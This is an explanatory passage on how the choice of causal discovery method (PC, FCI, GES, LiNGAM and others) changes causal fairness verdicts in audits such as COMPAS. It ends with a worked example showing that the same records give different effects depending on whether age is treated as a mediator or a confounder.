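# How the choice of causal discovery method changes fairness verdicts, and how to match the method to the audit

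## What a causal fairness audit measures and why it needs a graph

A causal fairness audit examines whether a protected attribute, such as race or sex, affects an outcome, such as a hiring decision or a risk score, and if so, how strongly and by what route. An ordinary statistical audit only reports the difference in outcomes between two groups. Discrimination law is one reason to go further, because courts typically apply a "but-for" test. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua) describes this test as the question of whether a person would have received a different outcome without the protected characteristic, which a difference between group averages does not answer.

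The standard example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts which defendants will reoffend. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) reports that in Broward County, Florida, the tool labelled non-white people high-risk 9 percentage points more often than white people. The outcome here is the label. Other studies of the same records use actual reoffending as the outcome, which makes them different audits.

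Several explanations could account for the 9 points. The tool might use race directly, or it might ignore race and use prior convictions, of which non-white defendants had more on record. Race might also have no effect, if the non-white defendants were younger on average for reasons that race did not cause and the tool rates young people as riskier. These explanations could also combine, and nobody can work out how much each contributes from the 9 points alone.

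Plečko and Bareinboim show this with two imaginary universities that both admit men 14 percentage points more often than women. At the first, the admissions staff ignore gender, but women apply more often to departments that reject most applicants. At the second, the staff ignore the department and favour men. An analyst could tell the two apart using a record of who applied where, because only the second has a gender gap within each department. But she would then have to know how department choice relates to gender and to admission, which requires a causal graph.

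### Reading a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram of variables and arrows in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly cause the second. As Plečko and Bareinboim point out, the missing arrows are the strong assumptions. Drawing an arrow from race to the risk label still allows the direct effect to be zero, while omitting the arrow assumes that it is zero.

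Prior convictions are a mediator in the COMPAS case, a variable through which race affects the label. Race may influence a person's record (through policing, for instance), and the record influences the score. A confounder is a common cause of the protected attribute and the outcome. Age has roughly this role, although it does not cause race. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore connect race and age with a dashed, double-headed arrow, which represents some unrecorded history that shaped both. One of their examples of such a history is China's one-child policy, which shifted the sex ratio towards males and applied mainly in cities, so sex and place of residence can correlate without either causing the other. In the COMPAS data, race correlates with age and sex, and Plečko and Bareinboim treat both as confounders.

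This sorting is easy to get wrong. Binkyte and colleagues describe the real Berkeley admissions data of the 1970s, the model for the two imaginary universities, as a case of confounding. But gender comes before department choice and may influence it, so department choice is a mediator. The gap that runs through it is therefore an effect of gender, which may or may not be objectionable.

The notation do(A = a) stands for an intervention. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines it as replacing the equation that normally determines a variable with a fixed value, as if someone outside the system had assigned that value in a randomised experiment. P(high risk | race = non-white) is the share of high-risk labels among people who are in fact non-white, whatever their ages. P(high risk | do(race = non-white)) is the share there would be if everyone in the population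 were non-white, with their ages unchanged and their prior convictions free to change in response. This hypothetical intervention separates the effects of race from differences that merely accompany it, such as differences in age.

An adjustment set is the group of variables an analyst must hold fixed to estimate an effect from observational data without bias. For the effect of race on the label along all causal routes, the set is age and sex. The analyst compares non-white and white people of the same age and sex, then averages the differences over the population's distribution of age and sex. The set must exclude prior convictions, because holding them fixed would remove the part of the effect that runs through them. An audit of only the direct effect must adjust for prior convictions as well.

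In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS using a regression that held criminal history, later reoffending, age and gender fixed. It found that the tool was 45 percent more likely to flag a Black defendant as a future offender than a comparable white one. This is a relative figure, so it can't be compared with the 9 points. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, disputes the analysis. The regression was meant to estimate something like a direct effect, but it held later reoffending fixed, which happens after the score and so can't be a cause of it. An auditor working from a graph would have to defend that choice.

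### The effects and their formulas

Write A for the protected attribute, with a₀ for the baseline group (white) and a₁ for the comparison group (non-white). Let y be the high-risk label, C the confounders and M the mediators. The observed gap, or total variation, is

TV = P(y | a₁) − P(y | a₀)

and the total effect replaces observing with intervening:

TE = P(y | do(a₁)) − P(y | do(a₀))

Splitting the total effect takes a stranger kind of quantity. Let M(a₀) be the offence record a person would have had if white, and Y(a₁, M(a₀)) the label that person would receive if non-white but with that same record. Y(a₀) is the label with race set to white and the record following suit. The natural direct effect and natural indirect effect are then

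NDE = P(Y(a₁, M(a₀)) = y) − P(Y(a₀) = y)

NIE = P(Y(a₀, M(a₁)) = y) − P(Y(a₀) = y)

An audit measures the direct effect by changing race while holding the record fixed, and the indirect effect by changing the record while holding race fixed. The two add up to the total effect when race does not alter how heavily the tool weighs the record, but otherwise they need not. In general, the total effect equals the direct effect of moving from a₀ to a₁ minus the indirect effect of moving back from a₁ to a₀.

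No one ever observes Y(a₁, M(a₀)). If no hidden common causes link the groups of variables, though, an auditor can compute all three effects from ordinary data:

TE = Σ_c [P(y | a₁, c) − P(y | a₀, c)] P(c)

NDE = Σ_c Σ_m [P(y | a₁, c, m) − P(y | a₀, c, m)] P(m | a₀, c) P(c)

NIE = Σ_c Σ_m P(y | a₀, c, m) [P(m | a₁, c) − P(m | a₀, c)] P(c)

Every term on the right is a frequency an auditor can count in the records, but the auditor needs the graph to know which variables belong under c and which under m.

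A direct effect of zero can hide discrimination because it is an average. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a hypothetical firm that disfavours women among younger applicants and men among older ones by the same margin, so the natural direct effect is zero even though gender enters every decision. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses group-specific effects, which average only over people who actually have a given value of the protected attribute and can reveal this kind of cancellation. At the hypothetical firm, female applicants are younger on average than male applicants, so the two biases do not cancel within either sex and the group-specific direct effects are not zero.

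The spurious effect is the part of the observed gap that the total effect does not account for. It runs along back-door paths, which *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) defines as paths with an arrow into the protected attribute. In the COMPAS case, these paths run through age and sex. Writers differ on whether the spurious effect should count against a decision-maker. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) notes that back-door paths are not effects of race and that causal definitions of fairness therefore permit them. Plečko and Bareinboim keep them in the audit because the American doctrine of disparate impact, which concerns neutral-looking rules that disadvantage one group more than others, can extend to such disparities.

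A path-specific effect is the effect carried along a chosen path or set of paths. To isolate the path race → juvenile offences → label, the analyst changes race along that path only and keeps it at its baseline value along every other path.

Counterfactual fairness is a criterion for individuals. Kusner and colleagues call a prediction counterfactually fair if, for a person with given characteristics, its distribution would be the same had that person belonged to another group. Checking this takes three steps: infer the person's unobserved background factors from the recorded data, change the protected attribute in the causal model's equations, and recompute the prediction. One way to satisfy the criterion is to predict only from variables that the attribute does not influence, directly or through others. Deleting the attribute is not enough. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red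 cars, and so do members of a certain race, who are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that prices by car colour, without using race, still overcharges members of that race.

Plečko and Bareinboim raise three objections to the criterion. First, it concerns the total effect, within which opposite effects can cancel out. If women perform better than men but their employer underpays them for equal performance, their salaries may equal what they would have earned as men. Second, it ignores spurious effects. The third objection is the most serious for an audit. Whenever there are mediators, data and a graph are not enough to check the criterion, and an auditor needs the equations themselves, which outsiders almost never have. Kusner and colleagues address part of the first objection by allowing path-specific variants.

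### The standard fairness model

Drawing every arrow among a dozen variables is hard, and many audits don't require it. Plečko and Bareinboim's standard fairness model sorts variables into only four categories: the protected attribute, the outcome, confounders and mediators. A variable is a mediator if the protected attribute may influence it, and a confounder otherwise. For COMPAS, age and sex are confounders, while juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge are mediators.

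They prove that the arrows inside each group do not affect the total, direct, indirect and spurious effects, so an auditor does not need to know whether juvenile offences influence the degree of a later charge. Some errors in a graph learned from data therefore matter more than others. A wrong arrow between two offence variables does not change these effects, but turning the link between race and age into an arrow from race to age moves age into the other group and changes what the auditor computes.

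The basic model assumes that no hidden common causes connect the groups. If something unrecorded, perhaps poverty, influences both the offence record and the score, the auditor may still be able to compute the total effect but not divide it into direct and indirect parts. Path-specific questions need more detail than two groups provide. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a judge who rules that the tool may use age, prior offences and the degree of the charge, but not juvenile offences or gender. That ruling allows some variables in each group and forbids others, so the auditor has to model the variables separately.

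### Redlining and explaining variables

Rulings like this one depend on which mediators are considered legitimate, and no formula specifies that. *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2023) calls a mediator a redlining variable if it is an illegitimate proxy for the protected attribute, and an explaining variable if it is a legitimate ground for the decision. It treats an indirect effect as unfair if it passes through a redlining variable and acceptable if it passes through an explaining variable. By a further convention, a path that passes through both kinds counts as explained. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) had earlier made a similar distinction between proxies and "resolving" variables.

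Data cannot settle which variables are legitimate and which are redlining, because in the graph the protected attribute influences both kinds, and both influence the outcome. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes a proxy as a descendant of the protected attribute "that we choose to label as a proxy". In their analysis of the COMPAS records, with reoffending as the outcome, Binkytė and colleagues class age as redlining wherever it turns out to be a mediator, but the judge imagined by Plečko and Bareinboim allows it. Both works treat prior convictions as legitimate, but an auditor who believes that they mostly record where the police patrol could reasonably call them redlining.

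Some legal definitions have empirical content. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) reports one by Prince and Schwarcz, under which proxy discrimination occurs when a variable is associated with the outcome because of a causal link between the protected characteristic and that outcome. Evidence can help show whether a variable meets this definition, but it can't settle whether the law should forbid what the definition covers. *Fair Enough?* (2023) advises discussing the role of each variable before computing any fairness metric, which seems right because a role assigned after the results are known is hard to trust.

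How to treat direct effects is also a normative choice. Binkytė and colleagues hold that a direct effect is always unfair. This rule fits the doctrine of disparate treatment, which prohibits using the protected attribute in the decision, but someone who thinks a medical risk score may properly take sex into account will reject it. The rule's verdict also depends on which variables the graph includes, because "direct" means only that the effect passes through none of them. If an audit omits the degree of the charge from the COMPAS data, any effect of race that runs through it will appear as a direct arrow from race to the label.

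### Where the graph comes from

An auditor can obtain a graph from experts, from experiments or from the data. Experiments are the most convincing source but the least available, since no one can assign people a race or a sex. Experts can rule out many arrows from timing alone, since a risk score, for example, does not cause earlier convictions. But *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination* (Maasch, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes expert knowledge in complex domains as often incomplete, absent or contentious. In a contested audit, each party may also bring an expert whose graph favors its side.

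Binkytė and colleagues observe that much of the earlier work on causal fairness assumed the graph was available. Auditors who cannot assume this turn to causal discovery, which infers the graph's arrows from patterns of dependence in the records and assumptions about how the data arose. Causal discovery is cheap, uses data the auditor already holds, and looks less partisan than a hand-drawn diagram. But the same patterns often fit several graphs equally well, and Maasch and colleagues warn that learned graphs often disagree with expert knowledge and can lead to conflicting conclusions about fairness.

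## How discovery methods build a graph and why they disagree

A discovery method searches for a graph that would produce the relations between variables in the records. PC and FCI use independence tests, GES and BOSS score whole graphs, LiNGAM examines the random noise, and Suppes-Bayes causal networks combine correlations with the order of events. NOTEARS and DAGMA treat the search as a numerical optimization problem. Some researchers also ask language models to propose a graph.

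### Two assumptions that link data to arrows

Most of these methods rely on the causal Markov condition, which requires each variable to be independent of its non-descendants given its parents (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026, *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*). A variable's parents are its direct causes, and its descendants are everything it affects. So if race affects a risk score only through prior convictions, race carries no further information about the score among people with the same number of prior convictions.

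Under the Markov condition, a graph implies a list of independences. Inferring a graph from independences requires the converse assumption, called faithfulness, that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Faithfulness fails when the effects along two routes cancel. In an example from Averin and colleagues, X raises Y by α per unit, Y raises Z by β per unit, and X also directly lowers Z by αβ per unit. X and Z are then independent, even though X affects Z both directly and through Y.

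One example is the employer who underpays women for equal performance, where the women perform better. If the effects cancel exactly, gender and salary are independent in the records. Binkytė and colleagues work out that, for a graph of this shape, a method that relies on faithfulness returns arrows from the protected attribute and the outcome into the mediator, which here gives gender → performance ← salary. This graph omits the discriminatory arrow from gender to salary and makes salary appear to cause performance.

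Mani, Spirtes and Cooper (2012), in *A theoretical study of Y structures for causal discovery*, note that for linear or discrete models the parameter values that break faithfulness have measure zero, so effects drawn at random would practically never cancel exactly. This is less reassuring in an audit, because the effects may not be random. For example, an employer might adjust pay until the averages for men and women match. Also, in a modest sample, two effects that nearly cancel look the same as two that cancel exactly.

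### PC: removing edges with independence tests

PC takes a table of records, a test of conditional independence and a significance level for that test. It assumes the Markov condition, faithfulness, a graph with no loops, and causal sufficiency, meaning that the records include every common cause of the variables in them. Under these assumptions, two variables share an edge exactly when no set of the other variables makes them independent. PC therefore starts with every possible edge and removes the edge between two variables if the test finds them independent given some set of the others.

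Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, trace the procedure through four variables, which could equally be race, age, prior convictions ("priors") and a risk score. Suppose that race and age each cause priors, that priors cause the score, and that there are no other causal relationships. Suppose also that race and age are unrelated, which is not true of the real COMPAS records.

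1. PC connects every pair of variables, which gives six edges.
2. It tests each pair with nothing held fixed. Race and age are independent, so the edge race – age goes. The other five pairs are related and keep their edges.
3. It tests the remaining pairs with one variable held fixed. Among people with equal priors, race is unrelated to the score, so race – score goes. Age – score goes for the same reason.
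4. It tries larger sets. Priors and the score stay related whether PC holds race, age or both fixed, and no other edge falls either. Three edges are left: race – priors, age – priors and priors – score.
5. It looks for colliders, variables where two arrows meet. Race and age both connect to priors but not to each other, and PC did not hold priors fixed when it removed race – age. It therefore draws race → priors ← age.
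6. It orients what follows from this. An arrow from the score to priors would create another collider, race → priors ← score. But PC removed race – score by holding priors fixed, which rules out a collider there. The arrow must be priors → score.

Step 5 determines the direction of the edges. If priors stood in the middle of a chain from race to age, or caused both, race and age would be related in the raw data, and the relation would disappear among people with equal priors. If race and age instead both affect priors, making priors a collider, they are unrelated in the raw data but become related among people with equal priors, where knowing someone's age gives some information about their race.

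An auditor who reads the finished graph would report that race affects the score through priors and has no direct effect.

### Equivalence classes and CPDAGs

The example is favourable because it includes age. Without age, PC has only the skeleton race – priors – score and the fact that race and the score are independent given priors. The chain race → priors → score implies that fact, but so do the reversed chain and a graph in which priors cause both race and the score. These three graphs form an equivalence class, which means no independence test can tell them apart. *Causal Discovery* (Magliacane, 2026) gives the rule, which goes back to Verma and Pearl, that all graphs in a class have the same skeleton (the same edges without their arrowheads) and the same colliders between variables that share no edge.

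PC therefore outputs a CPDAG, a graph that represents the whole class. An edge in the CPDAG is directed if it has the same direction in every member of the class, and undirected if its direction differs between members.

One correlation can change how many edges a CPDAG leaves undirected. Suppose race and age are correlated after all, so the race – age edge survives step 2. Because they now share an edge, step 5 no longer applies to them. Without that collider, step 6 cannot orient any edges, so all four stay undirected.

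Knowledge about timing can restore most of the arrow directions. Binkytė and colleagues sort variables into ordered tiers and forbid arrows from later tiers to earlier ones. With race and age in the first tier, priors in the second and the score in the third, only the edge between race and age stays undirected, but its direction determines whether age is a confounder or a mediator.

### How wrong tests spread through PC

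PC also assumes that its tests give correct results, which Averin and colleagues list as a separate assumption and consider the most fragile in practice. If a test finds a relation that doesn't exist, PC keeps a false edge, and if it misses a real one, PC removes a true edge and can also get the arrows around it wrong. In the four-variable example, missing the link between age and priors removes the collider, so race – priors loses its direction too, even though the test of race and priors was correct. Tests also become weaker as PC holds more variables fixed, because each comparison then uses fewer similar people.

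*Causal discovery methods in psychological research* points out that PC's results can depend on the order of the columns in the table. This happens because each edge removal affects which tests PC runs next. A variant called PC-stable finishes all tests of a given size before it changes the graph.

In an audit, PC has one advantage over methods that score whole graphs. If a company asks why the graph has no arrow from race to the score, the auditor can show the test that removed it, and the other side could dispute that test. But Mani and colleagues see this reliance on single tests as a weakness, because one test can force an edge out even when removing it makes the rest of the graph fit badly.

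### FCI: allowing for hidden common causes

Fast Causal Inference (FCI) drops the assumption of causal sufficiency. It removes edges with the same kinds of test as PC, but a remaining edge need not point one way or the other, since a hidden common cause could have produced it. FCI outputs a partial ancestral graph (PAG), in which each end of an edge has a tail, an arrowhead or a circle. A circle means that the end could be either a tail or an arrowhead, given the test results.

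On the race and age example, FCI finds the same three edges and collider as PC, but it draws race o→ priors ←o age. The arrowhead at priors means that priors do not cause race. The circle at race means that race may cause priors, an unrecorded variable may influence both, or both of these may hold. PC draws a plain arrow from race to priors only because it assumes there are no unrecorded common causes.

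The arrow from priors to the score still represents a causal effect with no hidden confounder. If a hidden factor such as poverty influenced both priors and the score, priors would be a collider between race and poverty, and holding priors fixed would make race informative about poverty, and so about the score. But the tests found race and the score independent given priors, so there is no such factor. Mani and colleagues call this arrangement a Y structure, in which two unconnected variables point into a third, which points to a fourth. They prove that the outgoing arrow is an unconfounded causal effect even when hidden causes are allowed, while the two incoming arrows need not be causal.

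The edge FCI establishes most firmly is priors → score, which nobody disputes, but it leaves open whether race affects priors, which is what the auditor wants to know. An auditor with PC's graph would report an indirect effect of race. Under FCI's graph, race might have no effect on the score, so to report the same effect she would have to argue from outside the data that no hidden history connects race with criminal records.

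An edge in a PAG is also less specific than an edge in a DAG. A PAG records ancestry, so an arrow from race to the score would mean that race affects the score, possibly only through other variables.

FCI can sometimes show that a hidden cause exists. Arrowheads at both ends of an edge mean that neither variable causes the other and that something unrecorded influences both. FCI can also handle selection bias, which matters for data such as COMPAS that contain only people who were arrested. Spirtes, Meek and Richardson (2013), in *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias*, show that FCI's output remains valid under selection bias if the analyst reinterprets the marks, though it is generally less informative. As *CauTion* (2026) notes, FCI inherits PC's sensitivity to bad tests, and the errors spread in the same way.

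### GES and BOSS: scoring whole graphs

GES, or Greedy Equivalence Search, uses no sequence of yes-or-no tests. It gives each candidate graph a score, usually the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Andrews, Ramsey and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Scalable and Accurate Discovery of DAGs Using the Best Order Score*, write in a form equivalent to

BIC = log-likelihood − (λ/2) · k · log n

Here k is the number of parameters and n is the number of records. The log-likelihood improves a graph's score when it fits the data better, and the rest of the formula penalises complexity. The analyst can raise λ above its usual value of 1 to get fewer edges.

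GES starts with no edges and repeatedly adds the edge that most improves the score, until no addition helps. Then it removes edges one at a time until no removal helps. It searches over equivalence classes rather than individual graphs, so its output is a CPDAG, like PC's. It makes nearly the same assumptions as PC, including causal sufficiency, and Glymour and colleagues report that the two reach the same equivalence class with unlimited data. With limited data they may differ, because GES scores an edge by its contribution to the fit of the whole graph.

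Like PC, GES goes wrong when the records omit a common cause, because it can account for the resulting correlation only by drawing an edge. In 2019, Glymour and colleagues knew of no GES-style method for hidden causes except hybrids such as GFCI, which runs GES and then prunes the result with FCI.

BOSS, the Best Order Score Search of Andrews and colleagues, searches over orderings of the variables. Given an ordering, it picks each variable's parents from the variables that come earlier, adding and then dropping candidates according to BIC. It then moves one variable at a time to the position with the best total score, and stops when no move improves the score.

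The order of the four variables affects how many edges BOSS needs. With the order race, age, priors, score, it finds the three true edges. With the order score, priors, race, age, it builds the graph backwards, with the edges score → priors, priors → race and priors → age. It then needs a fourth edge, race → age, because race and age are related among people with equal priors. BOSS selects the true order because the extra edge adds parameters without improving the fit.

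Andrews and colleagues prove that BOSS finds the right equivalence class given unlimited data, the Markov condition, faithfulness and a suitable family of distributions, provided that it finishes with the same removal phase as GES. They left that phase out of their own simulations because it did not seem to improve the results. BOSS's main attraction is its scale, which an audit with a dozen columns hardly needs. Andrews and colleagues ran it on up to 1,000 variables with an average of 20 connections each.

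### LiNGAM: finding direction in the noise

LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) can orient edges that PC and GES must leave undirected. It assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent noise, and that the noise is not Gaussian (bell-shaped).

Suppose X causes Y, with Y = X + noise, where X and the noise are each equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. If we predict Y from X, the errors have the same spread at every value of X. If we predict X from Y, the spread depends on Y. When Y is near its maximum of 2, X must be close to 1 and the error is tiny, but when Y is 0, X could be anything from −1 to 1. The errors are therefore unrelated to the predictor only in the true causal direction. If X and the noise were both Gaussian, the errors would be unrelated to the predictor in both directions.

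A common version, DirectLiNGAM, first finds the variable most independent of the errors left over when that variable is used to predict the others. It puts that variable first in the causal order, subtracts its influence from the rest, and repeats. Once the order is complete, it regresses each variable on the earlier ones and drops any edge whose coefficient falls below a threshold. The output is a DAG with a weight on every edge. Unlike PC and GES, DirectLiNGAM does not assume faithfulness, but its basic form does assume causal sufficiency.

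Binkytė and colleagues give the usual reason to expect Gaussian noise, which is that noise often adds up many small influences, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. Glymour and colleagues reply that a sum of independent parts can't be exactly Gaussian unless every part is. They concede that causal direction is harder to find the closer the noise comes to Gaussian, so in practice the noise has to be non-Gaussian enough to reveal the direction.

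A more basic obstacle in an audit is that LiNGAM is designed for continuous variables, while race, sex and most decisions are categorical. Nonlinear relations can also be a problem. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that LiNGAM did well on data with clearly non-Gaussian noise and worse where its linear assumptions failed.

### NOTEARS and DAGMA: continuous optimization

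NOTEARS and DAGMA use continuous optimization instead of a step-by-step search for edges. They gradually adjust numerical edge weights to fit the data, and the analyst then discards the small ones. The result looks like a finished DAG, but it can depend a good deal on this clean-up. When Andrews and colleagues compared DAGMA with BOSS, they changed DAGMA's threshold to 0.1 and used a separate technique to remove loops from its output. For linear data with Gaussian noise, they also converted the result to a CPDAG, because such data cannot determine the direction of every edge in a DAG. An auditor who skipped that conversion could mistake an arbitrary arrow between race and age for a finding.

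### Suppes-Bayes causal networks

*Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination* (Bonchi, Hajian and colleagues, 2015) presents the Suppes-Bayes causal network (SBCN), which was designed specifically to detect discrimination. Its nodes are individual values, such as "sex = female" or "income = low", instead of whole variables. It also uses a different idea of cause, from the philosopher Patrick Suppes, in which one event is a candidate cause of another if it comes earlier and makes the other more likely.

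The analyst supplies the time order. For the Adult income dataset, Bonchi and colleagues put age, race, sex and native country first, then education, marital status and relationship, then occupation and type of employer, and income last. The method draws an arrow from u to v if u comes no later than v and P(v | u) > P(v | not u). It then searches for the subset of these arrows with the best BIC score. The resulting graph for Adult has 92 nodes and 230 arrows.

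All the information about direction comes from the time order the analyst supplies, because if u makes v more likely, v also makes u more likely. The time order gives no direction between attributes on the same level, such as age and sex. Bonchi and colleagues prove that the method converges on the correct model when the order is correct and complete and an effect occurs only after all its causes have occurred. The last condition is implausible for a risk label, since it would mean that nobody gets the label without having every risk factor. They also show that the method finds at least part of the correct model under a weaker condition, that the causes of an effect are independent of each other.

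Bonchi and colleagues define the weight of an arrow from u to v as P(v | u) − P(v | not u). For an arrow from "non-white" to "high risk", this weight is the total variation, so an auditor should not read it as a direct effect.

### A test on data with a known graph

In a real audit the true causal graph is unknown, so it is hard to tell which method is right. Binkytė and colleagues therefore generated 100,000 records from a graph they had drawn themselves, with six variables, X1 to X6, and seven arrows. Each variable was a weighted sum of its parents plus Gaussian noise.

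PC, FCI and GES all returned the same structure, with all seven edges and four of them correctly directed. The other three were undirected and formed the line X3 – X1 – X2 – X4, which can be directed in four ways without creating a new collider. With suitable weights and noise levels, all four produce exactly the same distribution, so more data would not have helped. Knowing from another source that X1 comes before X2 would have settled X1 → X2 and also X2 → X4, because X4 → X2 would create a new collider at X2.

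LiNGAM directed every edge in its DAG, but with Gaussian noise the DAG was wrong and missed even the colliders that the other methods had found. When Binkytė and colleagues repeated the experiment with uniform noise, which makes every value in a range equally likely, LiNGAM recovered all seven arrows in the right direction. The result depended on the threshold for small coefficients. The graph was correct at 0.05 but gained a false arrow from X3 to X6 at 0.03.

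PC, FCI and GES agreed under nearly ideal conditions, with plenty of data, simple linear relations and no hidden causes. LiNGAM failed because the noise was of the wrong kind for that method. An auditor could not have told this from the graph it returned and would have had to check the noise separately.

### Why the graphs differ and what more data can fix

**Different assumptions.** More data cannot settle a disagreement that comes from assumptions. In the four-variable example, if unrecorded poverty influences both priors and the score, race and the score are related among people with equal priors, so PC never removes the edge between them. It draws an arrow race → score, which an auditor would read as direct discrimination even though the tool ignores race. A larger sample lets PC's tests detect this relation more reliably, which makes the false arrow more certain. FCI also keeps an edge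 between race and the score, but with a circle at race, and an edge in a PAG does not imply a direct effect.

**Undetermined directions.** The undirected edges in a CPDAG would stay undirected even with infinite data. An auditor can orient them with knowledge about timing, an experiment, or a stronger assumption such as LiNGAM's. If she has none of these, the data support every graph in the class equally.

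**Finite samples.** Unlike the other sources of disagreement, this one can in principle be removed by collecting more data. PC and GES approach the same equivalence class as the number of records grows, so when they differ on the same data, an auditor should first suspect that the sample is too small or the settings are mismatched. There is no general rule for how many records are enough. Glymour and colleagues explain that the usual guarantees hold only in the limit of infinite data and provide no error probabilities or confidence intervals for a graph learned from a given sample. Analysts often rerun the method on resampled records (bootstrapping) to see which edges are stable.

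**Settings.** A partial correlation measures how strongly two variables are related when others are held fixed. If it is 0.028 in 10,000 roughly Gaussian records, PC at a significance level of 0.01 keeps the edge, because its threshold is about 0.026. GES with the standard penalty omits the edge, because its threshold is about 0.030. Doubling the penalty (λ = 2), as Andrews and colleagues did for BOSS, raises the threshold to about 0.043. If the edge connects race to the decision, the auditor's verdict on direct discrimination depends on the software's default settings.

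With 20,000 records and the same correlation, both PC and standard GES would include the edge. The choice of penalty matters less as data accumulate, because the evidence for a real edge grows in proportion to the number of records while the penalty grows only with its logarithm. But a test at the 0.01 level finds a relation between unrelated variables about once in a hundred tries at any sample size, so the analyst has to lower the level as the sample grows. Similarly, LiNGAM with a threshold of 0.05 will drop a real coefficient of 0.04 however much data the auditor collects.

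## How one changed edge changes the fairness verdict

The example below is an invented audit with three yes-or-no variables, small enough to work out by hand. The protected attribute A is race (1 for non-white, 0 for white), the outcome Y is a high-risk label, and the covariate C is age at arrest (1 for under 30). The records cover 1,000 defendants, half of them non-white.

| Group | Defendants | High-risk labels | Share |
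|---|---|---|---|
| White, 30 or over | 300 | 60 | 0.20 |
| White, under 30 | 200 | 120 | 0.60 |
| Non-white, 30 or over | 100 | 25 | 0.25 |
| Non-white, under 30 | 400 | 260 | 0.65 |

The tool labels 285 of the 500 non-white defendants high-risk (0.57) and 180 of the 500 white defendants (0.36), so the observed gap is 0.21. Within each age group, the gap is only 0.05. The overall gap is larger because 80 percent of the non-white defendants are under 30, compared with 40 percent of the white defendants, and the tool labels young people high-risk far more often.

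### Age as a mediator or a confounder

Suppose the police tend to arrest non-white people at younger ages. Race then affects age at arrest, which makes age a mediator, and the graph has the arrows race → age, race → label and age → label. Nothing in this graph causes race, so the total effect equals the observed gap:

TE = 0.57 − 0.36 = 0.21

To split it, the auditor can use the mediation formula that Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, derives for a graph of this shape. The direct effect compares the races at each age and weights the differences by the ages of the white defendants, 60 percent of whom are 30 or over:

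NDE = (0.25 − 0.20) × 0.6 + (0.65 − 0.60) × 0.4 = 0.05

The indirect effect keeps the label rates of white defendants and changes only their ages, to match those of non-white defendants:

NIE = 0.20 × (0.2 − 0.6) + 0.60 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.16

Now suppose instead that the police treat all ages alike, and the county's non-white population is simply younger for historical reasons that race did not cause. Age is then a confounder, and the arrow between race and age points the other way. (The arrow is shorthand for that shared history, and the calculation is the same.) The auditor therefore adjusts for age, using the ages of all 1,000 defendants as weights:

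TE = (0.25 − 0.20) × 0.4 + (0.65 − 0.60) × 0.6 = 0.05

This graph has no mediators, so the total effect is entirely direct and the indirect effect is zero. The remaining 0.16 of the gap is spurious.

The records are identical, but the total effect is about four times as large under the mediator graph as under the confounder graph. A regulator who tolerated total effects of up to 0.10 would fail the tool under the mediator graph and pass it under the confounder graph. A regulator who prohibited any direct effect would fail it under both.

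The same switch happens with real data. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of gender on death among 299 heart-failure patients. Replacing an expert's graph with one from FCI moved all but one covariate from the indirect effect to the spurious effect.

### The weights in the direct effect

The direct effect is 0.05 in both graphs only because race adds the same 5 points at both ages. If the tool labelled 75 percent of young non-white defendants high-risk instead of 65 percent, race would add 5 points among older people and 15 among younger people, and the direct effect would depend on how much weight each age group gets. Pearl's formula for the mediator graph gives 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.09. The confounder graph, which uses the ages of the whole population, gives 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.11.

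Binkytė and colleagues give the population weights P(c) for both graphs in the same pair, and conclude that the direct effect does not depend on the arrow's direction. But the weights for the mediator graph should be P(c | a₀). The natural direct effect changes a white person's race while keeping their age at arrest the same, so the weights should come from the ages of white people. The population weights also include the ages of the non-white half, which race has already influenced.

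### Why the data cannot choose between the two graphs

All three pairs of variables are related in the table, whether or not the third variable is held fixed, although the link between race and the label at a given age is weak. With only 1,000 records, PC would miss that link. With a large enough sample, it keeps all three edges. It can identify a collider only where an edge is missing, so it returns a triangle of undirected edges. Six DAGs fit that triangle, and knowing that the label comes last still leaves two, the mediator graph and the confounder graph.

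Chickering (2013), in *A Transformational Characterization of Equivalent Bayesian Network Structures*, gives a quick way to check that the two graphs are equivalent. Reversing an arrow from X to Y produces an equivalent graph exactly when Y's parents are X's parents plus X itself. In the mediator graph, race has no parents and age's only parent is race, so reversing the arrow from race to age produces an equivalent graph.

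The two graphs fit the data equally well. Under the mediator graph, the share of defendants who are both young and non-white is P(non-white) × P(young | non-white) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Under the confounder graph, it is P(young) × P(non-white | young) = 0.6 × ⅔ = 0.4. The other cells of the table match too. Both graphs need seven parameters, so they also have the same penalty. Chickering proves that BIC always gives equivalent graphs equal scores, so GES has no basis for choosing between these two either.

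A fourth variable, such as a change in the rules for arresting minors, might reveal the direction of the edge between race and age at arrest. It must affect age at arrest but have no other connection with race. If race also affects age at arrest, the two causes form a collider there, which PC can detect. Without such a variable, the auditor needs outside knowledge. *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (2023) treats knowledge of which variables come before and after the protected attribute as a precondition for any causal estimate.

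### Losing the direct edge

Suppose age is a mediator, but the discovery method drops the weak edge from race to the label. The graph is now race → age → label, and the direct effect is zero by assumption. To estimate the total effect through this graph, the auditor pools the races within each age group. The tool labels 380 of the 600 younger defendants (0.633) and 85 of the 400 older ones (0.2125), so

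TE = (0.8 − 0.4) × (0.633 − 0.2125) ≈ 0.168

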